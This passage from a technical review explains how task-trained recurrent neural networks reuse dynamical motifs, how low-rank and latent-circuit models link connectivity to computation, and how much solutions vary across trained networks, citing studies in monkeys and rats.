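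DelayAnti and ReactPro served as a contrast. In DelayAnti, the stimulus stays on and the network responds in the opposite direction after a go signal. In ReactPro, the network responds towards the stimulus as soon as it appears. Activity in these two tasks lay in mostly separate subspaces. As the researchers moved from one rule input to the other, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location and its stability changed. Putting all the tasks in one network therefore doesn't by itself explain why other tasks share dynamics.

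The context period helps determine which motif a trial will use. During this period, the rule input moves the state to a starting position for the stimulus. States for tasks with similar stimulus computations started close together and began moving in similar directions when the stimulus appeared. Across all pairs of tasks, these distances and angles formed a continuum, with no clear division between pairs that share a motif and pairs that do not.

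To check whether the grouping depended on the network's design, Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings, including architecture, activation function and starting weights. They measured the correlations between the rows of each network's matrix. The patterns of correlation were more alike among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so the groups came from learning. Networks with tanh units had similar groups of task periods, although their individual units did not look specialised. This comparison shows which periods rely on similar units, but not whether they share fixed points. The researchers used interpolation to establish that fixed points were shared in selected examples, including some from networks with other activation functions.

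### Why ablating a cluster impairs only some tasks

The 2019 group had found that ablating a cluster of units impaired performance on some tasks but not others, but had not explained why. Driscoll and colleagues repeated the experiment in a 128-unit network and searched for the network's fixed points again with the cluster ablated.

One cluster was most active in the response periods of tasks with a delayed response. Ablating it barely changed the fixed points of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti during the stimulus period, but in the response period the ring hardly rotated towards the output directions, so the network could not use its memory to respond. Another cluster was active in the stimulus periods of the Anti tasks. Ablating it disrupted MemoryAnti but left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged in every period.

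These results suggest that an ablation harms a task only if it disturbs the fixed points that guide the state during that task. They are more informative than a drop in accuracy because they show which step of the trial fails and how. But the clusters do not match the motifs exactly. The sorting method arranges units in a tree by similarity, and the researchers had to choose where to cut it. They combined two neighbouring clusters to ablate the motif for remembering a category, and did the same for the motif for remembering a direction. In tanh networks, where motifs do not correspond to particular units, the same test would require ablating subspaces.

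### Learning a new task through its rule input

If a network can reuse its motifs, it should be able to learn a suitable new task without changing its recurrent connections. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some tasks, froze every weight, and added a rule unit for MemoryAnti. They then trained only the weights from the new unit to the recurrent units, which number 256 in a 256-unit network. The resulting constant input can move, create or remove fixed points.

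MemoryAnti combines the anti computation from DelayAnti with the memory and delayed response from MemoryPro. The researchers compared four kinds of pretraining, with five networks for each.

| Tasks in pretraining | Relevant motifs | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti and memory | Fast and successful |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti and memory | About as fast and successful as with all 14 |
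| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Slow or unsuccessful |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the network had practised reversing a direction, so the anti motif accounts for the difference in speed. Interpolation supported this explanation, because with the right pretraining MemoryAnti shared fixed points with DelayAnti in the stimulus period and with MemoryPro in the response period.

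Some networks without the anti motif eventually learned MemoryAnti. The one that the researchers examined had a new fixed point for the stimulus period, with a break on the path from DelayPro, but it still reused the old memory ring. A new constant input can therefore produce new dynamics even when the connections are frozen, so success at a held-out task does not prove that the network reused a motif.

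The researchers also held out each of the 15 tasks in turn. Performance on nearly all of them improved faster at first than in a network with every weight trained on that task alone. Performance on the two tasks that compare exact directions ended up worse than in such a network, as expected if they need motifs that no other task provides. ReactAnti also had a period unlike any other, but networks learned it easily with either kind of training.

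A new input may not be enough when the recurrent weights are more restricted. In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 100-unit networks whose weight matrices had only a few independent components. After the networks had learned DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, retraining the input weights for MemoryAnti gave less consistent results than retraining a separate 20-unit network that strengthened or weakened the components. The separate network had fewer weights than the input matrix, so its advantage did not come from having more weights to adjust.

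In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan called such networks "disembodied bags of neurons" and asked whether they could run a robot. In *Multitasking Recurrent Networks Utilize Compositional Strategies for Control of Movement*, Lazzari and Saxena (2025) trained a network to make ten types of movement with a simulated arm. The network reused motifs across similar movements and learned held-out movements through changes to its input weights.

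Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026) tested the same kind of network on a harder problem in *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*. They froze the network and searched for the moment-by-moment mixture of its ten rule inputs that would let it trace an unfamiliar path most accurately. The path combined a straight movement outwards with a curved return, then a curved movement outwards with a straight return. The final error was about 0.04, compared with 0.005 for a network in which ten learned modules, called adapters, modify the hidden state directly.

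The rule-input network shared more between movements than the adapter network did. Its subspaces for different movements overlapped by 0.69 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 in the adapter network, and its dynamics were also more alike across movements. The adapter network still transferred better, so extensive sharing evidently does not guarantee good transfer. Kumar and colleagues caution that they have not shown which feature of the adapter network makes it better. Part of its advantage depended on blending, because the gap shrank from about sevenfold to about 2.5-fold when each network could use only one rule or adapter at a time.

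### What a broken path leaves open

A break on the path between two inputs does not prove that the tasks have nothing in common. Interpolation follows a straight line, and Driscoll and colleagues point out that another path might have no break.

The one-unit network also illustrates this. Suppose task A sets b to −1 and task B sets it to 1. On the straight path between them, the lower fixed point disappears when b passes 0.53, and the state has to jump to the upper one. Now suppose a second input controls how strongly the unit excites itself, which is the factor 2 in the equation. Another route lowers this factor to 0.5 while b is still −1, then raises b to 1, and finally restores the factor to 2. The network has only one fixed point along this whole route, and it moves smoothly from a negative value to a positive one. A network with 20 inputs has too many routes to check them all.

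The result can also depend on which fixed point the researchers follow. They normally chose the one closest to the final state, but in the stimulus period of the category tasks they followed the closest unstable point because it seemed more relevant to the decision. The closest stable point was also shared, so this choice did not affect the conclusion. Their threshold on q for counting a point as fixed ranged from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, so some of the points are better described as slow. Two tasks might also use similar dynamics in neighbouring parts of the space without sharing a fixed point, and interpolation would miss this.

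### Following a disturbance through the trial

A newer method does not need fixed points at all. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, measures how a small push to the hidden state at one moment affects the state at every later moment. Let J_t be the Jacobian of the network's update from step t to step t + 1. The effect at step t of a push at an earlier step s is then the product

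P(t, s) = J_(t−1) J_(t−2) … J_s

The Green's operator is the collection of these matrices for all pairs of moments in a trial. It is far too large to store for a real network, but running the linearised network forwards gives the operator's effect on any push.

Two networks can have the same activity and the same eigenvalues and still respond differently to a push. In an example with two units, x shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step and y by a factor of 0.5. In network 1, y also adds its value to x at each step, while in network 2 it has no effect on x. If y starts at zero, it stays there, and the two networks produce identical activity. Pushing y up by 1 changes x in network 1 by 1 after one step, 1.4 after two and 1.51 after three, but never changes x in network 2.

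Hazelden applied the method to a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks, comparing how pairs of task periods responded to such pushes. Hazelden then tested whether pairs known to involve the same computation scored as more similar than other pairs. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-computation pair scores higher than a randomly chosen other pair.

| Basis of the comparison | AUC |
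|---|---|
| Task variance | 0.941 |
| Green's operator | 0.920 |
| Covariance of the hidden states | 0.852 |
| Strength of local amplification | 0.785 |

Guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, but shuffling the labels among periods of the same type still gave 0.812 for the Green's operator. Much of its score therefore comes from distinguishing types of period, such as stimulus periods from memory periods. The older and simpler measure did slightly better than the Green's operator.

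The new method is particularly good at showing when earlier activity matters. In ReactPro, long-range effects made up 1.7% of the total response to pushes, compared with 35.3% in MemoryPro. Both shares were about 0.05% before training, so the network had learned to carry information across the delay. However, the method is a linear approximation, so it describes only small pushes. Hazelden also found that the similarities between tasks vary from one network to another. In addition, the two category tasks can amplify pushes by nearly the same amounts but in substantially different directions, although Driscoll and colleagues found that they share attractors. Whether two tasks are found to share dynamics therefore depends on which property of the dynamics the researcher compares.

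### How training creates a motif

If a network has no suitable motif, training has to create one, often through a bifurcation. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) analysed how gradient descent behaves at bifurcations. Near a bifurcation, the network's state moves slowly along one or two directions, which define a curve or surface called the centre manifold. Disturbances along this manifold hardly fade, so the effects of small weight changes build up over the trial.

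The simplest case is x_(t+1) = (1 + μ)x_t, where μ depends on the weights and the bifurcation is at μ = 0. The sensitivity of x_t to μ is t(1 + μ)^(t−1) x₀. With x₀ = 0.1 and t = 25, it is 0.012 at μ = −0.2 but 2.5 at μ = 0, about 200 times as large. At the bifurcation, learning is therefore very fast along the direction in weight space that changes μ and comparatively slow along all others.

This can make tasks interfere with each other. Let a_m measure how strongly the error in task m is aligned with the sensitive direction, and let a be the sum of these values over all tasks. A training step changes the loss of task m in proportion to −a_m a. If a₁ = 3 and a₂ = −1, then a = 2, so the changes are proportional to −6 and 2, and the first task's loss falls three times as much as the second's rises.

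Hazelden and Shea-Brown saw this pattern in a network that had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and approach a repeating loop from others. It learned the fixed points abruptly, after about 8,800 training steps, while its error on the loop temporarily rose. The loop took far longer to learn, but the network eventually learned both, so a lack of capacity did not cause the pattern. The formula correctly predicted the direction of most of the main changes in loss.

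They also measured this sensitivity in a 15-task network while interpolating the fixation input between its values for the response and memory periods. In MemoryPro, the sensitivity peaked at the input values where a separate search found that the fixed points changed. The network had a ring in the memory period but only one stable fixed point in the response period, whereas in the single-task network of Driscoll and colleagues the ring persisted throughout the interpolation. A single stable point cannot store which direction to respond in, so this network would have to respond while its state was still moving toward that point. Networks that perform the same task may thus differ in whether the memory and response periods share a motif. Hazelden and Shea-Brown add that their sensitivity measure cannot establish reuse without a closer analysis of each task.

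### Building the modules in

*Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has separate parts from the start, whereas in all the networks above, researchers had to look for reusable parts after training. The model has six small recurrent networks, called modules, and a gating network that selects one of them at each step. It never receives a rule input.

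In one experiment, the model had to transform a list of six numbers. There were six possible operations, each shifting the numbers along the list by a different amount, and each task applied three of them in sequence. Each operation had a fixed length of three to five steps. During training, each module learned one operation, and the gating network learned how long each operation lasted.

To solve a new task, the model keeps its weights fixed and tries many sequences of modules in parallel. Whenever it receives the correct output for a step, it compares this with each sequence's prediction and tends to discard the sequences that fit badly. It found the right sequence in a single episode, even with correct outputs at only a few steps, and even for tasks four times as long as those in training. Without the gating network, the model succeeded only when it received the correct output at every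 step. A standard recurrent network with a task input learned the training tasks but failed on new ones unless it was retrained.

These conditions were favourable because the tasks consisted of six distinct operations and the model had exactly six modules. The experiment shows how useful separate modules can be for learning a new task, but it cannot show that the motifs of an ordinary network are equally separable.

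In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025) do not fix the number of parts in advance. One system divides trials into periods according to their inputs and correct outputs, and adds a new type of period when no known type fits. A recurrent network then uses a separate component of its weights for each type. The first system merged the fixation and memory periods, which have the same inputs and correct outputs, but it separated responding from memory in MemoryPro and in MemoryAnti into two types, because the responses relate to the stimulus in opposite ways. The two-task networks of Driscoll and colleagues had already reversed the direction during the stimulus period, and used one ring for both responses. The same tasks can therefore be divided into reusable parts in more than one way, and their description alone does not determine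 which division a trained network will learn.

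## Tracing the computation to the connection weights

Fixed points and motifs describe how a network's hidden state moves, but not which connections make it move that way. A network of 256 units has 65,536 recurrent weights, and their matrix usually shows no obvious pattern after training. Researchers have made progress by studying networks whose weights have a very simple form and looking for equally simple structure inside ordinary trained networks.

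### A network built from two vectors

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, start with two vectors, m and n, that have one entry per unit. The connection from unit j to unit i has the weight m_i n_j / N, so the whole matrix is

J = m nᵀ / N

Every column of J is a multiple of m and every row is a multiple of n, which means that J has rank one. For 256 units, 512 numbers determine all 65,536 weights. In this model the activation function acts on each unit's activity before the weights do:

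τ dh/dt = −h + J tanh(h)

Here h_i is the total input to unit i, and tanh(h_i) is its firing rate. Substituting for J turns the last term into m multiplied by n·tanh(h)/N. The second factor is a single number, so the recurrent input always points along m. Any part of h that points elsewhere gets no support from the connections and decays with time constant τ. The state soon becomes h = km, and only the amplitude k can still change:

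τ dk/dt = −k + (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(k m_j)

When k is small, tanh(k m_j) is close to k m_j, and the equation simplifies to

τ dk/dt = (s − 1)k, where s = m·n/N

The number s is the overlap of the two vectors. It measures how much of the pattern m the connections regenerate as the pattern leaks away. The solution is k(t) = k(0) e^((s−1)t/τ), and its behaviour depends on whether s is below, at or above 1:

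- With s = 0.8, the equation is τ dk/dt = −0.2k. The pattern decays with a time constant of 5τ, or 500 milliseconds if τ is 100.
- With s = 1, the connections replace exactly what leaks away. Near zero, k keeps whatever value it has, so the network has a perfect memory.
- With s = 1.2, k grows as e^(0.2t/τ). Zero is now unstable, so the smallest disturbance sends the state towards +m or −m and the network must choose.

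Suppose four units have m = (1, 1, −1, −1) and n = 1.2m. Units 1 and 2 excite each other with a weight of 1.2/4 = 0.3, as do units 3 and 4, and the weights between the two pairs are −0.3. The amplitude k stops growing when k = 1.2 tanh(k), whose nonzero solutions are k = ±0.79. The stable states are (0.79, 0.79, −0.79, −0.79) and its negative. This network stores one bit, like the single self-exciting unit described earlier, but spreads it over four units.

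An external input with pattern I adds a second direction, so the state moves in the plane that contains m and I. Near zero, the input changes k only in proportion to its overlap with n, so n determines what enters the memory, and m is the pattern that stores it. When s = 1, m is the direction of a line attractor like the one Mante and colleagues found, and n is its selection vector. The overlap must also be finely tuned in more realistic models. Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023), in *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, added low-rank structure to networks of spiking neurons and found that a rank-one decision network again needed an overlap near 1 to integrate evidence slowly.

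Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also added random weights with variance g²/N. Without the structured part, activity dies away if g is below 1 and fluctuates chaotically if g is above 1. With both parts, the random weights scatter the units' activity around the pattern m and reduce k. When the two parts have similar strength, each unit's activity can fluctuate chaotically while the average activity still follows m. Although the full matrix no longer has low rank, a single pair of vectors still organises the activity.

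A matrix of rank R is a sum of R outer products and produces R amplitudes that influence one another. Rank two was enough for Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic to design a network for context-dependent decisions. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) shows that the dynamics also depend on populations, which are groups of units whose entries in the connectivity vectors follow different statistics. With enough populations, R amplitudes can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system.

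### Which tasks need more than one population

In a commentary, Márton, Zhou and Rajan, in *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, discuss a 2022 study that trained networks on five tasks and asked how many populations each task needs. Four of the tasks cover every combination of rank one or two with one or two populations:

| Task | Rank | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a noisy stimulus | 1 | 1 |
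| Compare two values across a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Judge one of two stimuli, depending on context | 1 | 2 |
| Report whether two stimuli match across a delay | 2 | 2 |

The fifth task, a multisensory decision, also needed only one population.

The group established these numbers with a resampling test. In a rank-one network for the context-dependent task, seven values describe each unit: its entries in m and n, its weights from two stimulus inputs and two context inputs, and its weight to the output. The researchers treated each unit as a point in seven-dimensional space, fitted a single Gaussian to the points, drew new units from it at random and tested the resulting network. This network has the same averages and correlations as the original but none of its units.

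For the three tasks that need one population, the new networks did about as well as the originals, so the overall statistics of the weights were enough for those tasks. The new networks did worse on the other two tasks. Drawing the units from two clouds brought performance back up, although the fitted clouds for the matching task also needed retraining. Raising the rank did not remove the need for separate populations in the context-dependent task.

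Context-dependent decisions need separate populations because context acts by changing a unit's gain, the slope of its activation function at its current input. A unit with low gain passes on little of any change in its input. Suppose stimulus A affects k through population 1 and stimulus B affects it through population 2, each with a strength of 1 at full gain. In context A, the context input raises population 2's total input to 1.8, where the slope of tanh is about 0.1. This reduces the strength of B's effect on k to about 0.1, while A's stays at 1.

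In a single random population, a unit's sensitivity to context is unrelated to the stimulus it carries. If the context input lowers the gain of a random half of the units to 0.1, the strengths of A and B both fall to 0.55, so the network cannot select one over the other.

This helps explain why the 2019 group found a separate set of units for each of the tasks Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2. The rule input in those networks silenced softplus units, which also lowers their gain. The context-dependent task needs at least two populations, but one network in the 2022 study, trained with different settings, solved it with three and had a fourth that took no part in it.

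### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

A network trained without any limit on its rank has no m and n to read off. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, look for a small circuit hidden in its activity. They model the activity h of the large network as h = Qx, where x holds the activity of a few nodes. Each column of Q is a pattern across the large network that represents one node, and the columns have length 1 and lie at right angles. The nodes follow the equation

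dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

and must also produce the network's output, through w_out x. An optimisation algorithm adjusts Q and the three small weight matrices until the circuit reproduces both the activity and the output. It never uses the weights of the large network, which leaves them free for a test. If the circuit is right, then

w_rec = Qᵀ W_rec Q

Suppose the pattern for node 1 is q₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and the pattern for node 2 is q₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. If units 3 and 4 each inhibit units 1 and 2 with a weight of −0.5, the formula adds four weights of −0.5, each multiplied by ½, so node 2 inhibits node 1 with a weight of −1. The formula also shows how to alter this connection in the large network. Adding 0.4 q₁q₂ᵀ to W_rec weakens it by 0.4. Each of the four weights rises by 0.2, to −0.3, and the connection between the nodes becomes −0.6.

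Langdon and Engel trained networks of 50 units to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, then fitted circuits with eight nodes to their activity. Two nodes represented the contexts, two the directions of motion (left and right), two the colours (red and green), and two the choices. In their main example, the circuit captured 96% of the variance in activity on new trials. The matrix QᵀW_recQ correlated with the circuit's fitted connections at r = 0.89.

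In this circuit, each sensory node excites its matching choice, and each context node inhibits the sensory nodes of the other feature. Langdon and Engel tested both kinds of connection in the large network. When they weakened the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes, colour began to influence choices on motion trials. When they weakened the excitation from red to the right choice, the network chose right less often on colour trials. The small circuit had predicted both effects, which is stronger evidence for it than the quality of its fit.

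They found inhibition of the irrelevant stimulus in all 200 networks they trained from different starting weights, although in some it was stronger for one side than for the other. They explained why other methods had missed this inhibition. When they trained a linear decoder to read motion from one of these networks, irrelevant motion appeared at full strength along the decoder's axis. Pushing the activity along this axis hardly changed the network's choices, while an equal push along the circuit's motion axis shifted them.

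Langdon and Engel applied the same method to the monkey recordings of Mante and colleagues, who had concluded that irrelevant stimuli reach prefrontal cortex almost unsuppressed. The fitted circuits again inhibited the irrelevant stimulus. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the nodes and refitted the model, much of the suppression disappeared, as in the older analyses. The irrelevant stimulus was also less suppressed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which is consistent with suppression mattering for behaviour. But nobody perturbed the monkeys' neurons to test this, and the circuit's subspace accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey's activity and 7% in the other's.

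### How context selects a stimulus

Researchers thus disagree about what makes the irrelevant stimulus lose its influence. The input to the decision circuit might change with context, the recurrent dynamics might change, or context might inhibit the irrelevant stimulus. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, put these proposals on one scale. They assume a line attractor that points in the same direction in both contexts. To solve the task, a network needs s·i, the final movement along the line after a pulse of evidence, to be larger when the stimulus is relevant. The difference between contexts splits exactly into two terms:

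Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

A bar marks the average over the two contexts, and Δ marks the difference between them. The term s̄·Δi comes from a change in the input, and Δs·ī comes from a change in the dynamics. Pagan and colleagues further split the input term into two parts, one for input changes along the line and one for changes at right angles to it.

In the two-dimensional example used earlier for the line attractor, the first coordinate was the position along the line. With the same coordinates, all three pure mechanisms let a motion pulse move the state by 2 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context:

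| What context changes | Motion context | Colour context | Difference along the line at once | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | s = (1, 1), i = (1, 1) | s = (1, −1), i = (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | s = (1, 1), i = (1, 1) | s = (1, 1), i = (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, along the line | s = (1, 1), i = (2, 0) | s = (1, 1), i = (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

A real network can combine these mechanisms in any proportion. Inhibition of the irrelevant stimulus describes the connections, so it does not have its own row. Pagan and colleagues place an idealised version of the inhibitory circuit entirely in the second row. But Langdon and Engel found that their networks also select stimuli through the selection vector, and they regard this as a local, linear description of the same inhibition.

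Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of coordinates, since the same network, with the same behaviour, can be described by its units' firing rates or by their total inputs. Let G be the diagonal matrix of the units' gains in a given context. In a rank-one network, the final effect of a pulse with pattern I is proportional to nᵀGI. If h stands for firing rates, the pulse moves the state by GI and the selection vector points along n, so context changes the input. If h stands for total inputs, the pulse moves the state by I in both contexts and the selection vector points along Gn, so context changes the dynamics.

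Pagan and colleagues point out that Mante and colleagues analysed their networks in terms of total inputs, which ruled out a changed input from the start. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 newly trained networks, using firing rates instead. Most of these networks still relied mainly on changed dynamics, so the original conclusion about trained networks also holds for firing rates.

### Rats that solve the task differently

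Training seems to favour one part of the range of solutions, but animals may use solutions outside it. Pagan and colleagues built networks by hand to implement any chosen combination of the three pure mechanisms. All of these networks performed the task and produced averaged trajectories like those recorded in monkeys and rats, so such trajectories cannot show which mechanism an animal uses.

Pulses of evidence can at least narrow down the mechanism. The researchers trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of clicks, each from the left or right and at a high or low pitch. Depending on the context, the rats had to report the more common side or pitch. The researchers used recordings from 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats to estimate how far a click moved the activity along the choice direction in each context. If context changes the input along the line, the difference between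 contexts should appear immediately. With either of the other mechanisms, it should build up gradually.

The results varied widely between rats that all performed well. Some rats' results also differed between the two features, so a rat's result for side did not predict its result for pitch.

The theory also predicts behaviour. If the effect of a click takes time to differ between the two contexts, a click just before the decision should matter almost equally in both, but if the difference is immediate, the effects of late clicks should differ as much as those of early ones. The researchers measured the neural effect from clicks in the first half of the sound and the behavioural effect from clicks in the second half. The slopes of the two effects over time had a correlation of −0.73, negative as predicted. This supports the view that the variation reflects real differences in mechanism rather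 than just noise in the recordings, although the correlation rests on only 14 data points, two for each rat.

### Experiments that could separate the mechanisms

The click experiment cannot distinguish changed dynamics from a changed input at right angles to the line, because both act gradually. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also look like a changed input. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the monkey recordings.

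Zhang, Feng and Min, in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, looked for the difference in the connections. They prove that in a rank-one network, in terms of firing rates, the selection vector points along n in every context. Context can then act only on the input. To get changed dynamics, they built a rank-three network in which each stimulus first drives an intermediate amplitude, which then drives the decision. The total effect of a stimulus on the decision is

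E_total = E_(input→decision) + E_(input→intermediate) × E_(intermediate→decision)

Suppose the direct term is 0 and the stimulus drives the intermediate amplitude with a strength of 2. If context changes the last factor from 0.5 to 0, the total falls from 1 to 0, although the stimulus still drives the intermediate amplitude just as strongly.

This suggests that networks with higher-dimensional weights can make more use of changed dynamics. In 3,892 networks trained without a limit on rank, the effective dimension of the weight matrix had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the share of selection due to changed dynamics. In networks with high-dimensional weights, some units' responses to a pulse rose and then fell before the choice, as expected of an intermediate step. The variance in these additional activity patterns also predicted the share due to changed dynamics, with a correlation of 0.90.

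Zhang and colleagues then constructed two networks that use different mechanisms but have identical activity. Measuring activity alone cannot distinguish them, so one has to intervene or examine the connections. In the two-dimensional example, one could push the state by 1 at right angles to the line and wait. The state would end up 1 further along the line if s is (1, 1), and 1 further back if s is (1, −1). Doing this in both contexts would show whether s changes between them. Pushing the state is easy in an artificial network, but in an animal it requires stimulating chosen patterns across many neurons while recording from them.

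The location of the change also helps show whether the dynamics or the input changed. Changed dynamics must arise in the region that makes the decision, while a changed input can arise earlier, in sensory areas or in the pathways from them. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* supports early selection and models auditory cortex with a rank-one network. Pagan and colleagues consider the evidence on early selection mixed and suggest that its use may vary between tasks and individuals.

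### What a small model can leave out

A fitted model can reveal only mechanisms that its form allows. For example, when described in terms of firing rates, a rank-one model would show context-dependent selection as a change in the input, even if the recorded network relied on a change in its dynamics. A latent circuit has one node for each input and output that the researchers specified, so a variable they did not think of has no node of its own.

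The activation function also matters. Langdon and Engel found inhibition in networks whose units' activity cannot go below zero, whereas Tolmachev and Engel found saturation in tanh networks. Tolmachev and Engel gave each fitted circuit the same activation function as the network it described.

Researchers also cannot decide from the rank of the weight matrix alone whether a small model is appropriate. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, removed connections at random from low-rank networks. This makes the matrix full-rank, but a few eigenvalues still stand apart from the rest, as they do when one adds random weights to a low-rank matrix. The dimension of the activity can mislead too. According to Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, noisy inputs that vary in many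 directions can make activity high-dimensional even when the weights have low rank. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, write that researchers still do not fully understand the balance of structure and disorder in recurrent connections.

Finally, the equation w_rec = QᵀW_recQ is exact only under conditions that cognitive tasks seldom meet, including a perfect fit and inputs that vary in enough directions. Even when the equation holds, it leaves most of the large matrix undetermined. A 50-unit network has 2,500 recurrent weights and an eight-node circuit has 64, so many different networks can contain the same circuit.

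## Checking the result against other networks and known answers

Finding a network's fixed points, motifs and circuit explains one network. Training starts from random weights and uses random trials, so a second run produces a different network, which may reach the same accuracy in another way. In one MemoryPro network, for example, the ring of fixed points persisted into the response period, while in another it was replaced by a single stable point.

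### Three solutions with two units

Even a tiny task can have solutions that differ in kind. Suppose a linear network with two units follows h(t + 1) = W h(t), starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) after two steps. These three weight matrices all do this exactly:

| Rows of W | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Stays at a fixed point |
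| (0, 0) and (2, 0.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | Dies away |
| (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | Keeps circling |

The loss depends only on step 2, so it cannot distinguish the three kinds of solution, but running the network for one more step can. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-unit tanh networks on a longer version of this task and found the same three kinds. Some good solutions formed a continuous family, while others were isolated in the space of weights. The solution a network reached depended on its starting weights.

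### What different designs have in common

Larger networks can agree surprisingly well. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to remember three bits, to produce sine waves and to integrate one of two inputs depending on context. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, 30 for each of the 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty.

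The researchers first compared the geometry of the activity, meaning how the hidden states are arranged relative to one another. By this measure, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function. They then compared the fixed points. In the three-bit task, they started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where the state went. From this they built a graph with fixed points as nodes and arrows showing the probabilities of moving between them. The graphs were very similar across all designs. In the sine-wave task, the fixed points did not differ systematically between designs either. The fixed points in both tasks resembled those that Sussillo and Barak had found.

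All designs integrated evidence along an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of the points on it depended on the activation function. Standard networks integrated evidence using a single eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks used many. The method requires networks to have equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers left out the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number. The solutions of these excluded networks may have differed most.

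These results affect what we can infer from a match between a network and a brain. If a property appears in every design that learns a task, we should expect it in a brain region that performs the task too, so finding it there is weak evidence about how the region is built. A match on a property that varies between designs is stronger evidence.

### Tasks that allow several solutions

Turner and colleagues found that networks' solutions vary much more in tasks that depend on timing or on a single late response. They trained 400 standard networks on each of three tasks, with 20 to 50 units per network. In one task, the network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart and has to produce its own pulse the same interval after the second. Some networks follow a different path through the space of hidden states during each interval, while others use one path for both. In these networks,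 the first pulse starts a countdown from the longest interval, and the second pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on the path.

The two kinds of network perform equally well on the intervals they were trained on. If the second pulse comes much later than in training, a network that uses one path responds before the pulse arrives, while the state of the other example network enters a limit cycle. The researchers reduced each network to a graph showing how its state moves with and without pulses, and four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. Activity on ordinary trials predicted a network's type better than chance, but not perfectly. Type also depended on architecture, since the most common type in one gated design did not occur in any of the 400 standard networks.

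Turner and colleagues conjecture that a task allows more solutions if it requires an informative output only at the end of the trial. The tasks in the universality study require one throughout. The networks that Turner and colleagues trained on context-dependent integration differed in degree but not in kind, which fits this explanation. Some properties can also be the same across networks while others vary. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, several internal structures produced the same rhythms, but the units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most training runs.

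### Measuring how much solutions vary

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this variation, which they call solution degeneracy, in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights to about the same small error. They then measured degeneracy at three levels:

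- In behaviour, it is the standard deviation of the networks' errors when the trial or the delay is twice as long as in training.
- In dynamics, it is the average distance between pairs of networks according to dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how their states change over time.
- In weights, it is the average difference between pairs of recurrent weight matrices, after renumbering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible.

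| Change | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| More feature learning | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

When the researchers made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output, the dynamics varied less from network to network. This supports the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalizes this idea. In its version, a linear map connects minimal networks of ReLU or softplus units that solve the same hard tasks, but a network trained in the usual way need not be minimal.

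Feature learning describes how far training changes a network's internal activity. In lazy learning, the opposite case, the network solves the task with small changes to its random starting weights, using patterns of activity it already has. To control the amount of feature learning, Huang and colleagues divided the network's output by a factor γ and scaled the learning rate to match. A larger γ makes training change the weights more.

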